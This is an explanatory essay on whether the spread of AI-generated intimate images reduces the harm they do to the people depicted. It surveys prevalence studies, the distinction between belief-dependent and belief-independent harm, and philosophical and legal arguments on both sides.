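# Does widespread synthetic media reduce the harm of fabricated intimate images?

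## Fabricated intimate images and the kinds of harm they do

A fabricated intimate image is a nude or sexual picture or video of a real, identifiable person that someone made or altered without that person's consent, and that shows something that did not happen. This excludes software-generated pornography that resembles nobody in particular, which Döring and Le (2026) treat as a separate change in how people produce pornography. Researchers also use other names for fabricated intimate images, such as "deepfake pornography" and "non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery". These names do not all cover the same images, which makes it harder to count victims.

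Fabricating an intimate image of someone is one form of image-based sexual abuse, which means taking, making, sharing or threatening to share real or fabricated intimate images without consent. The older and more familiar form is the genuine leak, in which someone shares a real intimate picture or video without the consent of the person in it. Sextortion is demanding money, images or acts by threatening to publish intimate images of someone, and the images can be real or fabricated.

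Some writers argue that fabricated images will do less damage as they become more common, because nobody will believe they are real. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the kind of harm and who suffers it.

### From photo editing to one ordinary photograph

Fakes of this kind are older than AI. Noelle Martin, an Australian, was 18 when she found that people had taken pictures of her from social media, edited them and posted the results on pornographic sites, according to SBS News' *Deepfakes, blackmail and heartbreak*. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos that carried the faces of female celebrities, according to *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). The word, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", soon became the general name for realistic fakes made with AI. Those face swaps started from an existing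 pornographic video. In her February 2026 slides, *AI Tech Abuse*, Nicola Henry, a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne who has led much of the survey research on the subject, describes apps and websites that turn a photograph of a person into a nude. One ordinary photograph is enough, and most people have one online. Some users now make such images in public, and a November 2026 study set out to measure how often this happens on the social network X.

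The technical quality of fabricated images has improved, but the bigger change is that more people can make them and more people can be depicted in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by an international panel of experts, describes schools where pupils have made pornographic images of their classmates, mostly girls. Few of those pupils could have made the images with a photo editor.

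### How many people this has happened to

In the most recent large survey, a team led by Henry questioned more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. They published the results in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* in late 2026. Seven percent had experienced at least one form of AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). In Australia the figure was 7.7 percent. The team counted people who said that someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one. Almost 87 percent of those affected reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Google funded the research, and its trust and safety researchers are partners in the wider project, according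 to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*.

Men reported the abuse more than twice as often as women, at 10.2 percent against 3.8 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, describes non-consensual sexual imagery made with AI as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. These findings can both be true because they may measure different things. Surveys count each person once, and only if they know it happened to them and will tell a researcher, while a count of images in circulation would include an actress who appears in a thousand videos a thousand times. Men may also be quicker to recognise the abuse. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, they were nearly twice as likely as women to call themselves quite familiar with deepfake pornography. Threats probably play a part too. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*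 (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which men were more likely than women to report threats to share their intimate images.

These explanations for the gap are conjectures, but the gap itself is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, since men also reported higher rates than women in two earlier studies of digitally altered images. Women in the 2026 survey, however, reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. A count of victims that treats every case as equal would not show this difference.

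The 7 percent figure could be too low or, less probably, too high. Henry says in The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) that the true number may be higher, because some people never learn that an image of them exists. But the figure also includes people threatened with the release of an image, and although they have certainly been abused, the blackmailer may never have made the image.

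Some summaries of the subject still cite an older and much lower figure, 2.2 percent. It comes from a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries that Umbach and colleagues ran in May and June 2023. Of those surveyed, 1.2 percent said that someone had created deepfake pornography of them, 1.3 percent that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2 percent that someone had threatened to. The 2.2 percent counts everyone who reported any of these, and some people reported more than one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats 2.2 percent as the share of people who said someone had generated such images of them, but the figure for creation alone is 1.2 percent.

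The difference between 2.2 and 7 does not show that the abuse tripled in three years, mainly because the researchers counted different things. In 2023 they asked people who had reported some experience with digitally altered images whether the material was a video, and then whether that video was a deepfake. The first question would have excluded a woman whose classmate had fabricated a nude still image of her. The 2026 figure includes still images, which the newer apps mostly produce.

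The surveys also cover different countries. The 2023 survey left out Britain but included Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea and Spain, and Belgium had the lowest rates of all. Australia appears in both surveys, at 3.7 percent and then 7.7, but those figures aren't comparable either because the definition changed. On average, only 28.1 percent of respondents in 2023 knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so some of any later increase could come from people learning what to call an experience they had already had. Both figures cover the whole period since respondents turned 18, so neither gives a yearly rate. The abuse has very probably grown, but we cannot tell from these two surveys by how much.

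Neither survey covers children. The best figures for them come from Adelaide University researchers, who surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. AI played a part in more than one in four cases of image-based sexual abuse in that sample, according to *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026) from ICMEC Australia, the child-protection charity that supported the work. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reported that at least one in 25 had experienced AI-related sexual victimisation online before turning 18 or had a close friend who had, so the share who were themselves targeted must be smaller. Boys were again more likely than girls to be targeted when AI was involved, though girls suffered more online sexual victimisation overall.

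Fabricated images still account for a minority of image-based sexual abuse. Umbach, Henry and Beard went back to the 2023 data and found that 22.6 percent of adults had experienced at least one form of this abuse, whether the images were real or fabricated. Zheng reported in *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, an RMIT University article on the same survey, that about one adult in seven had experienced threats alone. So if the spread of fakes makes people doubt intimate images in general, it would affect many more people than the victims of fakes.

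### Harm that needs a believer and harm that does not

Suppose someone sends a school's governors a fake sexual picture of one of its teachers, and the governors dismiss her because they think it may be real. This harm is belief-dependent, meaning it occurs only if others think the image is, or may be, real. The harm of a breakup can also be belief-dependent, if the partner leaves because he takes the picture as proof of an affair.

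Fabricated intimate images can cause belief-independent harm, which occurs even when everyone knows that the image is fake. The usual examples are humiliation, fear and a sense of violation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes classroom cases. A boy might make a nude image of a girl in his class, pass it round, and tell everyone how he made it as part of the joke. The girl is still humiliated, and she may be afraid of what he will do next.

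Both belief-dependent and belief-independent harms can include inward distress and outward consequences. A teacher may lie awake because she fears that the governors will believe the picture. Her distress depends on belief, and it would ease if she could be sure they disbelieved it. A viewer may also accept that a picture is false and still think a little less of the woman in it. This resembles what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which false information tends to keep shaping people's judgement after they have been told, and accept, that it is false. If that happens with intimate images, then some damage to a person's reputation is belief-independent.

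A fabricated image can also do harm through what people think others believe. The governors might be quite certain that the picture is fake and still dismiss the teacher because they expect the parents to believe it. Common knowledge would protect her, in the technical sense of something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. This requires far more than each governor privately having heard of deepfakes.

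When a leaked image is real, the victim can still escape some of the belief-dependent harm if others come to think it may be fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. The term suggests a politician escaping a scandal, but a woman whose former boyfriend has posted a real video of her can raise the same doubt.

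### One person's harm and everyone's

People who disagree about whether the spread of fakes makes things better or worse sometimes mean different things by harm. Some mean the harm to a single person who is targeted, while others mean the total harm, which is roughly the average harm per person multiplied by the number of people affected. These two measures can move in opposite directions.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 victims suffer an average of 10 units of harm each, 6 belief-dependent and 4 belief-independent, for a total of 1,000 units. If fakes become so common that nobody believes any of them, and this removes all of the belief-dependent harm and none of the rest, the average falls to 4 units, a 60 percent reduction. But if the same cheap apps have also raised the number of victims to 300, the total rises to 1,200 units. In this example, total harm exceeds its original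 level once there are more than 250 victims, even though the average victim suffers less than before.

Reversing the split also changes the answer for the individual. If 4 units of harm depend on belief and 6 do not, perfect disbelief removes only 40 percent of the harm to each victim. Widespread disbelief can therefore remove at most the share of the harm that depends on belief. Reducing the rest would take something else, such as a softening of the stigma.

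The sum is a simplification, because a person who is targeted twenty times does not suffer exactly twenty times as much. It also leaves out people who have not yet been targeted. More than a third of the adolescents in the Australian study worried that someone could use AI to make fake images of them or of people they cared about, and that worry should count toward the total.

The average harm per victim can also be misleading. An image that someone makes for private use and never shares probably does less damage than one that circulates in a workplace. If the new apps mostly add private cases, the average will fall even though no victim in either situation is better off.

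### The saturation hypothesis

Saturation is when fabricated intimate images are so common that people know any intimate image may well be fake. Because it depends on what people know, the share of adults who have been targeted does not measure it directly. A society with few victims could reach saturation through news coverage alone, and one with many victims could fall short of it if the public has barely noticed.

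The saturation hypothesis is the claim that saturation removes most of the harm these images do to the people shown in them.

As worded, the claim concerns harm to each person shown, so an increase in the number of victims would not refute it, though it might matter for policy. The claim would gain support if viewers who knew that fakes were common treated the person in a picture much as if they had never seen it, if victims whose friends and employers all disbelieved the image reported far less harm than victims whose denials people doubted, or if blackmailers' threats lost force. Victims of genuine leaks should also benefit if the doubt extends to real images. The claim would lose support if viewers accepted that an image was fake and penalised the woman anyway, if victims said the worst harm would have occurred even if nobody had believed the image, or if harm in comparable cases stayed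 level while public awareness rose.

Direct tests are scarce because synthetic media has not clearly reached saturation. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States and found strong condemnation of the abuse but little familiarity with the technology. Most of what researchers have learned from victims comes from people whose friends, families and employers may have had no reason to suspect the picture was fake.

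## The case that saturation removes most of the harm

Because there is so little direct evidence, defenders of the saturation hypothesis reason mostly from what photographs mean to viewers and what a sensible viewer would conclude once fakes were everywhere. They agree that a fabricated intimate image does most of its harm because viewers mistake it for a record of something that happened, but they differ about what would change if viewers stopped making that mistake. The philosopher Thomas Wells argues that people would have no good reason to make much of the image. Marco Viola of Roma Tre University and Cristina Voto of the University of Turin expect perpetrators to lose interest and spread fewer images. Other writers add that victims of genuine leaks could deny that the pictures are real.

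### Wells on why a shrug is the fitting response

Wells starts from the premise that almost anyone can now make a fabricated intimate image of almost anyone else, and there is good evidence for this. According to *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, a realistic picture takes seconds and a realistic video half an hour, and one popular app processed more than 600,000 photos within fifteen days of its launch. Perpetrators in the study *There is nothing fake about the harm* also described the process as easy. One man had found a tool by searching the web, and another was "really surprised at how easy it was". Wells's argument builds on this ease, but the researchers see it as a reason why the abuse is so widespread and persistent.

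His next premise is that the ease of making these images becomes common knowledge. School governors, for instance, then need not fear what parents will believe. The sender also knows that nobody will take the picture for real, so he gains little by sending it, and the woman in it can stop wondering what her colleagues secretly believe.

The least obvious premise is Wells's view that privacy is control over what other people think they know about you. On this view, a fabricated nude invades a woman's privacy when her neighbours believe it, because they think they know something about her that she never chose to let them think. If privacy were only a matter of keeping true facts hidden, the picture could not invade it, since the body shown is a guess made by software, and that seems wrong. Wells's account also implies that she regains her privacy once her neighbours stop believing the picture,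 because nobody then thinks they know anything new about her.

Wells concludes that once everyone knows how people make such images, the fitting response to one is a shrug. That could be correct even if most people went on reacting badly, whereas the saturation hypothesis is about how much harm people actually suffer. To get from Wells's conclusion to the hypothesis, a defender has to add that people will eventually feel and act as they have reason to, which often happens slowly or not at all.

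The account of privacy can also be doubted when the image is real. A man might watch a woman through a hidden camera and wrongly believe that he is watching an actress in a film. He does not think he knows anything about her, yet most people in her position would say that he had invaded their privacy. If they are right, privacy includes control over who sees us and over what they believe, and viewers' disbelief restores only part of it to the victim of a genuine leak. The example does not apply to fabricated images, because nobody has seen the woman's body.

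Wells's concessions about sharing, bullying and the first victims narrow the claim considerably. A picture that its maker keeps private is the easiest to dismiss. Someone who sends it round an office does something further to the woman in it, and pupils who use a fake to torment a classmate are bullying her whether or not anyone believes it. In the ten-country survey of 2023, people reported the posting or sending of deepfake pornography about as often as its creation. The concession on sharing therefore covers a large part of the abuse that victims know about.

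Disbelief that develops years later does not help the first victims, the people shown in such images before common knowledge has formed. There could be many of these victims, because common knowledge forms in one group at a time. A woman's colleagues may all know about the apps while her grandparents or the members of her church have never heard of them.

### Viola and Voto on why perpetrators would lose interest

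Viola and Voto first made their argument in an Italian essay, *La diffusione non consensuale di contenuti intimi ai tempi dei deepfake* (2021), and then in English in *Designed to abuse?* (2023), where they call their position "qualified optimism". They focus on why people spread intimate images.

Viola and Voto borrow a distinction from the philosophy of testimony. Followers of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, hold that we may believe what others tell us unless we have some reason to doubt it. Followers of David Hume want independent grounds before they believe. Viola and Voto argue that most of us treat photographs the way Reid's followers treat testimony. They quote the philosopher Kendall Walton, who observed that a photograph of Mr X in bed with Mrs Y is more useful for extortion than a sketch of the same scene.

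This trust has a sensible basis, because a camera records what is in front of it largely without anyone deciding what the picture will contain. But it also depends on the belief that anything that looks like a photograph came from a camera. When people learn that software produces such pictures in great numbers, they can no longer assume this, and they should move towards Hume's position and ask for other evidence.

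Viola and Voto then claim that people who seek out non-consensual images care less about how the images look than about the real event behind them, which gives the viewer a sense of intimacy with the person shown. They cite a study of websites that host this material, in which about a fifth of the photos came with personal details such as the victim's name or age. They also use Walton's example of Chuck Close, who painted portraits that look like photographs. A viewer who learns that a Close self-portrait is a painting feels less "in contact with" him and, if the picture is a nude, may also feel less embarrassed. If fabricated images disappoint viewers in the same way, and the disappointment spreads to everything that looks like a photograph, perpetrators will find the images less alluring and share fewer of them.

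Some experimental evidence supports Viola and Voto's claim about allure. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a research review, describes an experiment in which 27 women and 30 men looked at pictures of models in lingerie or swimsuits. All the pictures were real, but the researchers told participants that they showed either real people or artificially generated ones. Participants reported more arousal the more real they thought a picture was. But the models were strangers who had posed for the camera, so the experiment does not show how viewers would respond to a picture of someone they know, or whether less aroused viewers are also less likely to forward a picture.

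Other evidence counts against them. Some people make and watch pornography openly labelled as fake, usually of celebrities, so knowing that it is fake does not put everyone off. Viola and Voto acknowledge this but set labelled fakes aside as a different phenomenon. However, the classroom cases, where a boy tells everyone how he made the picture, look more like labelled fakes than like stolen photographs. Motives also vary. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* cites American adults who had shared real intimate images for reasons such as having fun with a friend or collecting upvotes, which users of some websites give to posts they like. An audience might well reward a real picture more than a fake, but a joke between friends does not obviously need a real one.

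Viola and Voto do not treat their forecast as a reason to leave the problem alone, because victims need the law's protection now and viewers will change their habits slowly. They imagine people thirty years from now who share intimate images with a partner and worry less about the partner leaking them than about the partner doubting they are real.

### Crippen on photographs and paintings

Matthew Crippen, another philosopher, starts from similar premises. In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* (2023), he argues that deepfakes are dangerous largely because people take them for photographs and assume photographs show what happened. As that assumption weakens, he expects the harm to individuals to shrink.

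Crippen supports this with comparisons. Artists have exhibited a nude sculpture of Donald Trump and a nude painting of Stephen Harper, then Canada's prime minister. The public took both as political commentary, apart from some complaints about taste. He thinks photorealistic deepfakes of the same men in the same poses would have caused far more protest. He also recalls that middle school classmates made an amateur newspaper suggesting he was involved with prostitution. He was a little hurt, but the harm was minimal because nobody believed it.

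These examples isolate the effect of belief fairly well, but they are favourable to the argument. Two of the targets were heads of government or candidates for the office, who could easily respond in public. The school newspaper example involved text, and Crippen himself says that pictures affect people in ways that text usually cannot. A sexual rumour about a boy may also do less damage than the same rumour about a girl.

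Crippen draws on Immanuel Kant's argument that if everyone lied whenever it suited them, nobody would believe anyone and lying would stop working. He uses this argument, which Kant made to show that lying is wrong, to suggest that malicious deepfakes will stop working as they become common. He still expects new forms of bullying and finds it hard to imagine a future in which nonconsensual sexual deepfakes are unproblematic.

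### Cover for the victims of genuine leaks

The claim that fakes will protect people whose real images leak is almost as old as the word "deepfake". A Reddit user called Gravity_Horse made it when the technique first drew public criticism, according to Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018). He admitted that what his community did was "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding" to the women concerned, but argued that real sex videos posted in revenge would lose their effect because people could dismiss them as fakes. He had an obvious interest in making this argument. He also argued that technology can detect forgeries as well as create them, but a reliable detector would weaken the protection he described, because it would expose a woman who falsely called a real video fake.

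The blogger Johnson first expected deepfakes to make blackmail easier but came to think they would make it impossible (*Implications of Synthetic Media*, 2022). Johnson reasons that when every computer user can produce a convincing fake, the victim can always deny the picture, and no third party can be sure without more context. Viola and Voto make the same point about a scam email that one of them received in April 2020. The sender claimed to have webcam footage of the recipient watching pornography and demanded $2,000 in bitcoin within 24 hours. Viola and Voto argue that if people knew how easy fakes were to make, the recipient would hardly care about the threat and could call the video a forgery even if it existed.

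The argument is strongest when the person sharing the image is a stranger who has no other evidence. A former partner usually has more. Viola and Voto open their essay with a young nursery teacher near Turin who lost her job in 2018 after her former boyfriend sent intimate pictures and a video of her to his football group chat. He could have told the group when and where she sent them, and perhaps shown the messages. To claim the images were fake, she would have had to lie to parents who knew them both, and call him a liar. That is more uncomfortable than denying fabricated images, which only requires telling the truth. Experiments can test whether viewers accept such denials.

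Johnson also suspects that people will send more nude pictures once they can claim they are fake. If he is right, some of those pictures will leak, and genuine leaks will increase along with fakes.

### How much doubt a flood of fakes would justify

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported. A short calculation can put a size on the loss. Let g be the share of people who have a genuine leak in circulation, and f the share who have a fabricated intimate image in circulation. Suppose that a viewer comes across an intimate image of someone, that real and fabricated images look alike, and that the viewer knows nothing else about it. The chance that the image is real is then

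g / (g + f)

In a group of 1,000 people, if g is 1 in 200, five have a genuine leak in circulation. If f is 1 in 1,000, one person has a fabricated image in circulation, and five of the six images are real. If f rises to 1 in 10, there are 100 fabricated images and still five real ones. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any survey.

| Share of people with a fabricated image | Fabricated images per 1,000 people | Genuine leaks per 1,000 people | Chance that a given image is real |
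|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Most of the fall in the probability that an image is real comes early. By the time one person in fifty has a fabricated image in circulation, a viewer should already think that any given image is probably fake. This is the arithmetic's strongest support for the saturation hypothesis, because it means that saturation does not require nearly everyone to have been a target. This doubt protects victims of both leaks and fakes, since the viewer cannot tell the images apart.

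The protection shrinks quickly when the viewer knows something else. If a former boyfriend posted the image, and this is 20 times as common among genuine leaks as among fabricated images, the odds of 5 to 100 become 100 to 100, and the chance that the image is real goes back up from 5 percent to 50 percent. Knowledge about the person, which her friends may have, matters in the same way. If she belongs to a group in which 1 person in 20 has suffered a genuine leak, the chance that the image is real is 33 percent even when f is 1 in 10.

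The people whose judgement matters most may also act on a low probability. A headteacher who worries about scandal, for example, might act on a one-in-twenty chance that a picture of a member of staff is real. If viewers instead hold a picture against someone in proportion to the chance that it is real, the total amount of suspicion stays the same as fakes spread. When f is 1 in 1,000, six people each bear 83 percent of full suspicion, which adds up to five people's worth. When f is 1 in 10, 105 people each bear about 5 percent, and the total is again five. Each of the 105 people is much better off than a victim would have been before, as the saturation hypothesis predicts, but total belief-dependent harm falls only if viewers ignore small chances altogether.

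The calculation also shows a tension between Wells's argument and Viola and Voto's. Disbelief depends on a high rate of fakes, but Viola and Voto predict that disbelief will lead perpetrators to spread fewer images. If f fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200 while g stayed the same, the chance that an image is real would return to 50 percent, and the images would regain some of their power. The number of fakes could therefore settle at a level where viewers remain half convinced. Both predictions could still hold if perpetrators lost interest in real and fabricated images at the same rate, because the ratio of fakes to real images would then stay the same.

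### What has to hold

Saturation removes most of the harm to each victim only if viewers know roughly how common fakes are, apply that knowledge to people they know, and stop judging someone once they disbelieve the image. Only a small part of the harm can occur whether or not viewers believe the image. Viola and Voto's forecast of fewer images also depends on the people who spread them wanting authentic images.

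| What has to hold | Where the argument relies on it | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers know the rates | Wells's premise of common knowledge; the g/(g+f) calculation | Surveys of awareness; experiments on which images people doubt |
| Viewers apply the rates to people they know | The promise of cover for genuine leaks; Wells's account of privacy | Experiments on whether people accept a denial |
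| Viewers stop judging once they disbelieve | Wells's shrug; Crippen's comparison with painting | Experiments in which viewers learn that an image is fake; the history of forged pictures and rumour |
| Little harm is belief-independent | The step from disbelief to most of the harm | Interviews and surveys with people who have been targeted |
| Perpetrators want a real record | Viola and Voto's prediction of fewer images | Trends in the number of images; perpetrators' stated motives |

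Defenders of the saturation argument sometimes assume that public awareness of deepfakes is already enough to remove most of the harm. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the Conflict Studies Research Centre in Britain, judged that the public expects deepfakes so firmly that they "no longer have the power to shock". Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputes this. Expecting fakes in general is easier than doubting a particular picture of a colleague, especially when it comes with gossip that seems to fit, and a viewer who dislikes her may not want to doubt it.

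Viewers who don't believe a fake might still judge the person it depicts. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, follows the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris in arguing that a fake can link a person with an act in viewers' minds without convincing them that it happened. Some complaints also don't depend on belief, since Claire Benn, a philosopher at the Australian National University, holds that a deepfake can be an image "of us" in a sense that gives us grounds to object to its creation.

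The conditions also have to hold for the same viewer. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of viewers know the rates, 80 percent of those apply them to the person in the picture, and 80 percent of those then stop judging her. Only 51 percent of all viewers would stop judging her. If 60 percent of the harm depends on belief and falls in proportion to the share of viewers who stop judging her, saturation removes 31 percent of the total harm to her. To remove more than half, each of the three figures would have to be about 94 percent or higher, or about 82 percent if 90 percent of the harm depended on belief.

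## The case that the harm does not depend on being believed

Defenders of the saturation hypothesis think of a fabricated intimate image mainly as a false report about someone, which does little damage if nobody believes it. Their critics think the maker also uses the person in the picture sexually without her consent, takes over her likeness, degrades or threatens her, or intrudes on her privacy, and that he can do all of this without fooling anybody. However, much of the critics' writing is about whether he wrongs her, while the saturation hypothesis is about whether he harms her.

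### Wrongs without harm

Wronging someone means violating a claim she has on other people, while harming her means making her life go worse. One act usually does both. But a trespasser who walks through a house while the owner is away, breaks nothing and leaves no trace has wronged the owner without harming him, which philosophers call a bare wronging.

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that making a fabricated intimate image can be a bare wronging, meaning a wrong that does no harm. He uses a thought experiment by Carl Öhman. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online, and someone else uses software to turn them into a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that she will never learn of the video and that nobody else can see it or hear about it. Kirkpatrick agrees with Öhman that most people would still think the maker had done something wrong.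 Since nothing in her life has changed, harm cannot be the reason. He concedes that some readers will not share this judgement, and calls the result an "intuition stalemate".

A defender of the saturation hypothesis can accept all of this, because the hypothesis is not about whether the maker acted well. The thought experiment even helps the defender a little, since it suggests that there is no harm until somebody, possibly the victim herself, reacts to the video.

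Critics could count every violation of a person's authority over her image as a harm. The hypothesis would then be false by definition, and no survey or experiment could test it. The dispute is only worth having if harm means things like distress, fear, lost work and damaged relationships. But separating harms from wrongs also limits what the hypothesis can justify. If saturation tripled the number of images and made each one nearly harmless, it would still triple the number of wrongs, and a legislature might punish them for that reason alone.

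### Consent

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, argues that a person has a complaint about the making of a fabricated intimate image, before anyone shares it, because they did not consent to it. The argument starts with real images. A couple secretly filmed having sex in a rented flat have a complaint even though there was nothing wrong with the sex, so sexual images need consent separate from consent to the sex itself.

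Benn then argues that a fake can still be an image "of" someone. It can look like her, and it can come from a photograph that her body helped to produce, as a footprint comes from a foot. Resemblance alone may not be enough. In an example Benn takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill but does not depict him, because nothing connects the trail to him. Editing a photograph does not usually break this connection. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and nobody thinks that a filter on a real nude removes the need for consent. Benn accepts that the connection can become too weak, for instance if an image uses a single pixel of someone's skin colour.

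The last step is that adding sexual material to an ordinary picture turns it into pornography, because one can reasonably expect the audience to treat it that way. Making pornography of someone without their consent wrongs them. Accepting a website's terms of service does not count as consent, since few people understand them and, Benn suggests, nobody can give open-ended sexual consent.

The complaint does not depend on what viewers believe, so labelling the image "fake" would not change it. Benn also considers whether the complaint could rest on stigma or damage to reputation, which is roughly where defenders of saturation place most of the harm. Benn rejects this because a person could still object to a fake that showed only sex that nobody in their society stigmatises.

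The best reply is that Benn has changed the subject from harm to wrongdoing. Benn says the argument does not depend on empirical research, and the paper ends by suggesting that makers can wrong people who "are not necessarily harmed". Since no evidence about harm could refute the argument, it cannot show how much harm there is. It does help explain what a victim might be upset about. Learning that nobody believed the picture will help her a great deal if she is upset about what her colleagues might think, but not much if she is upset that someone used her.

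### Taking over someone's likeness

A related argument is that the maker takes something that belongs to the person's identity. Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney, two American law professors, called deepfakes "digital impersonation", and other scholars wrote of "persona plagiarism", in which the maker credits his own invention to the person shown. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, prefers the second idea for pornographic fakes, because their makers decide what the woman appears to do rather than pretend to be her. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, a say in how realistic images and recordings present them. A fake could violate this right even if only the person portrayed ever saw it.

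De Ruiter gives this right two foundations. The first is Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends. A maker who uses a woman's face for his own purposes violates it whatever anyone believes, but this again shows that he wrongs her, not that he harms her. The second is that other people help to form our identity, largely through our face and voice, and a realistic fake interferes with that process. This is closer to a harm, but it weakens if nobody believes the fake, because then nobody has a reason to change their idea of her. Two of the women de Ruiter quotes worried about how believable the videos were, as a defender of saturation would expect.

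The victim is the one viewer who almost always knows from the start that the image is fake, so whatever she feels at seeing her own face in it does not come from being deceived. De Ruiter argues that people find it hard to dissociate themselves from their own moving faces. The exception is a victim who starts to doubt her own memory, a danger Rini and Cohen (2022) explore in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*. In one study they cite, people who saw doctored video of themselves cheating at a gambling game signed false confessions. Public awareness of fakes should make that less likely, though Rini and Cohen think a person could know that a recording might be fake and still be unsure.

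Kirkpatrick puts the point about likeness in terms of authority. If a man owes you £50 and you steal his chequebook, forge his signature and pay yourself exactly £50, you have wronged him even though the sum is correct. He argues that making a frame-by-frame fake of a pornographic actor's real scene likewise wrongs the actor, even though it gives viewers no new information. Watermarking the fake does not remove the wrong, just as forging the cheque is still wrong if the bank spots it.

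The comparison is apt, but it also supports the other side. If banks stopped honouring cheques, forging one would still be wrong, but it would cost the victim almost nothing. Those who argue that saturation reduces the harm expect something similar to happen with fabricated images.

### Degradation, threats and forced denials

An insult can hurt without containing any factual claim. In Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024), Clare McGlynn, a law professor there, argues that the abuse is meant to drive women offline and put them "back in their box". When a man sends a woman a fabricated sexual picture of herself, it frightens her because of what it reveals about him, and knowing that her friends would recognise it as fake would hardly reassure her.

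Rini and Cohen call one version of this harm "virtual domination". They describe Reddit users who casually ordered videos of particular actresses in sex acts they specified, and others who asked for videos of former girlfriends or acquaintances. These users wanted to see a specific woman do whatever they chose, which a genuine leak could not give them. Their requests count against Viola and Voto's forecast that perpetrators will lose interest when images no longer record real events.

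McGlynn and Toparlak, in *The ‘new voyeurism’*, also describe an "invisible threat" that now pervades the lives of all women and girls. If they are right, the threat harms even women nobody has targeted, and saturation would increase that harm by giving each woman more reason to expect a fabricated image of herself. Someone who thinks saturation reduces harm can answer that part of this fear depends on the image being believed, since a woman dreads it partly because it could cost her a job or a relationship. But that does not cover her fear of what the sender will do next.

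Rini and Cohen's other argument concerns public denials. They say a person suffers "illocutionary harm" when others illegitimately pressure her into saying something she would rather not say. They illustrate this with a legend about the American politician Lyndon Johnson, which they think is almost certainly untrue. Johnson supposedly wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. When an aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he only wanted to make the man deny it. Their updated version involves a fake video. Most people realise it is probably false, but comedians joke about it and journalists hint at it until the targeted politician has to call a press conference. Rini and Cohen hold that the politician has been harmed even if everyone accepts the denial at once.

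This harm is real even if nobody believes the video, but it does depend on an audience that finds the video remarkable. If there were a similar video of every candidate, reporters would have little reason to ask about this one. Saturation might therefore reduce the harm through boredom as well as disbelief, a point that defenders of the saturation argument have not emphasized. Boredom would probably help a politician more than a schoolgirl, because her classmates may have seen many fakes of strangers and still be very interested in one of her.

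### Privacy when the picture is false

The critics disagree with each other about whether a fake violates privacy. Benn thinks it does not, because nobody intrudes on the person's actual private life and the violation is only simulated. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (2025), Keren-Paz, a professor of private law at Sheffield, argues that information is private because of its subject, whether or not it is true. Keren-Paz compares private subjects to genes. If a gene is private, so is every variant of it. A person's naked body is a private subject, so a picture of it invades her privacy whether the picture is accurate or invented.

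Keren-Paz also argues on practical grounds that if privacy law protected only true facts, victims would have to dispute in court whether those facts were true. A gay teenager from a religious family who wants to stop someone outing him should not have to litigate whether he is gay. Lawsuits also draw attention to what the victim wants to keep private, he notes, citing Citron's work on sexual privacy.

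Keren-Paz says that English law already largely accepts this reasoning for fakes that look real. He extends it, more tentatively, to images that viewers know are fake. This extension directly challenges Wells, who holds that a woman regains her privacy when her neighbours stop believing the picture. In Keren-Paz's view she does not, because they are still looking at a picture of her body and talking about it.

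Keren-Paz is more cautious than other critics about images that the maker never shares. McGlynn and Toparlak would make creation a crime whether or not the victim knows, but he opposes any liability for making an image purely for one's own use. If the image gets out, he would hold the maker responsible even without fault, as the law does when water escapes from a reservoir and floods a neighbour. He also sees much to support liability if the person depicted learns that the image exists, even if nobody has distributed it. In that case the harm comes from her knowing about the image, so nobody else needs to believe it or even see it.

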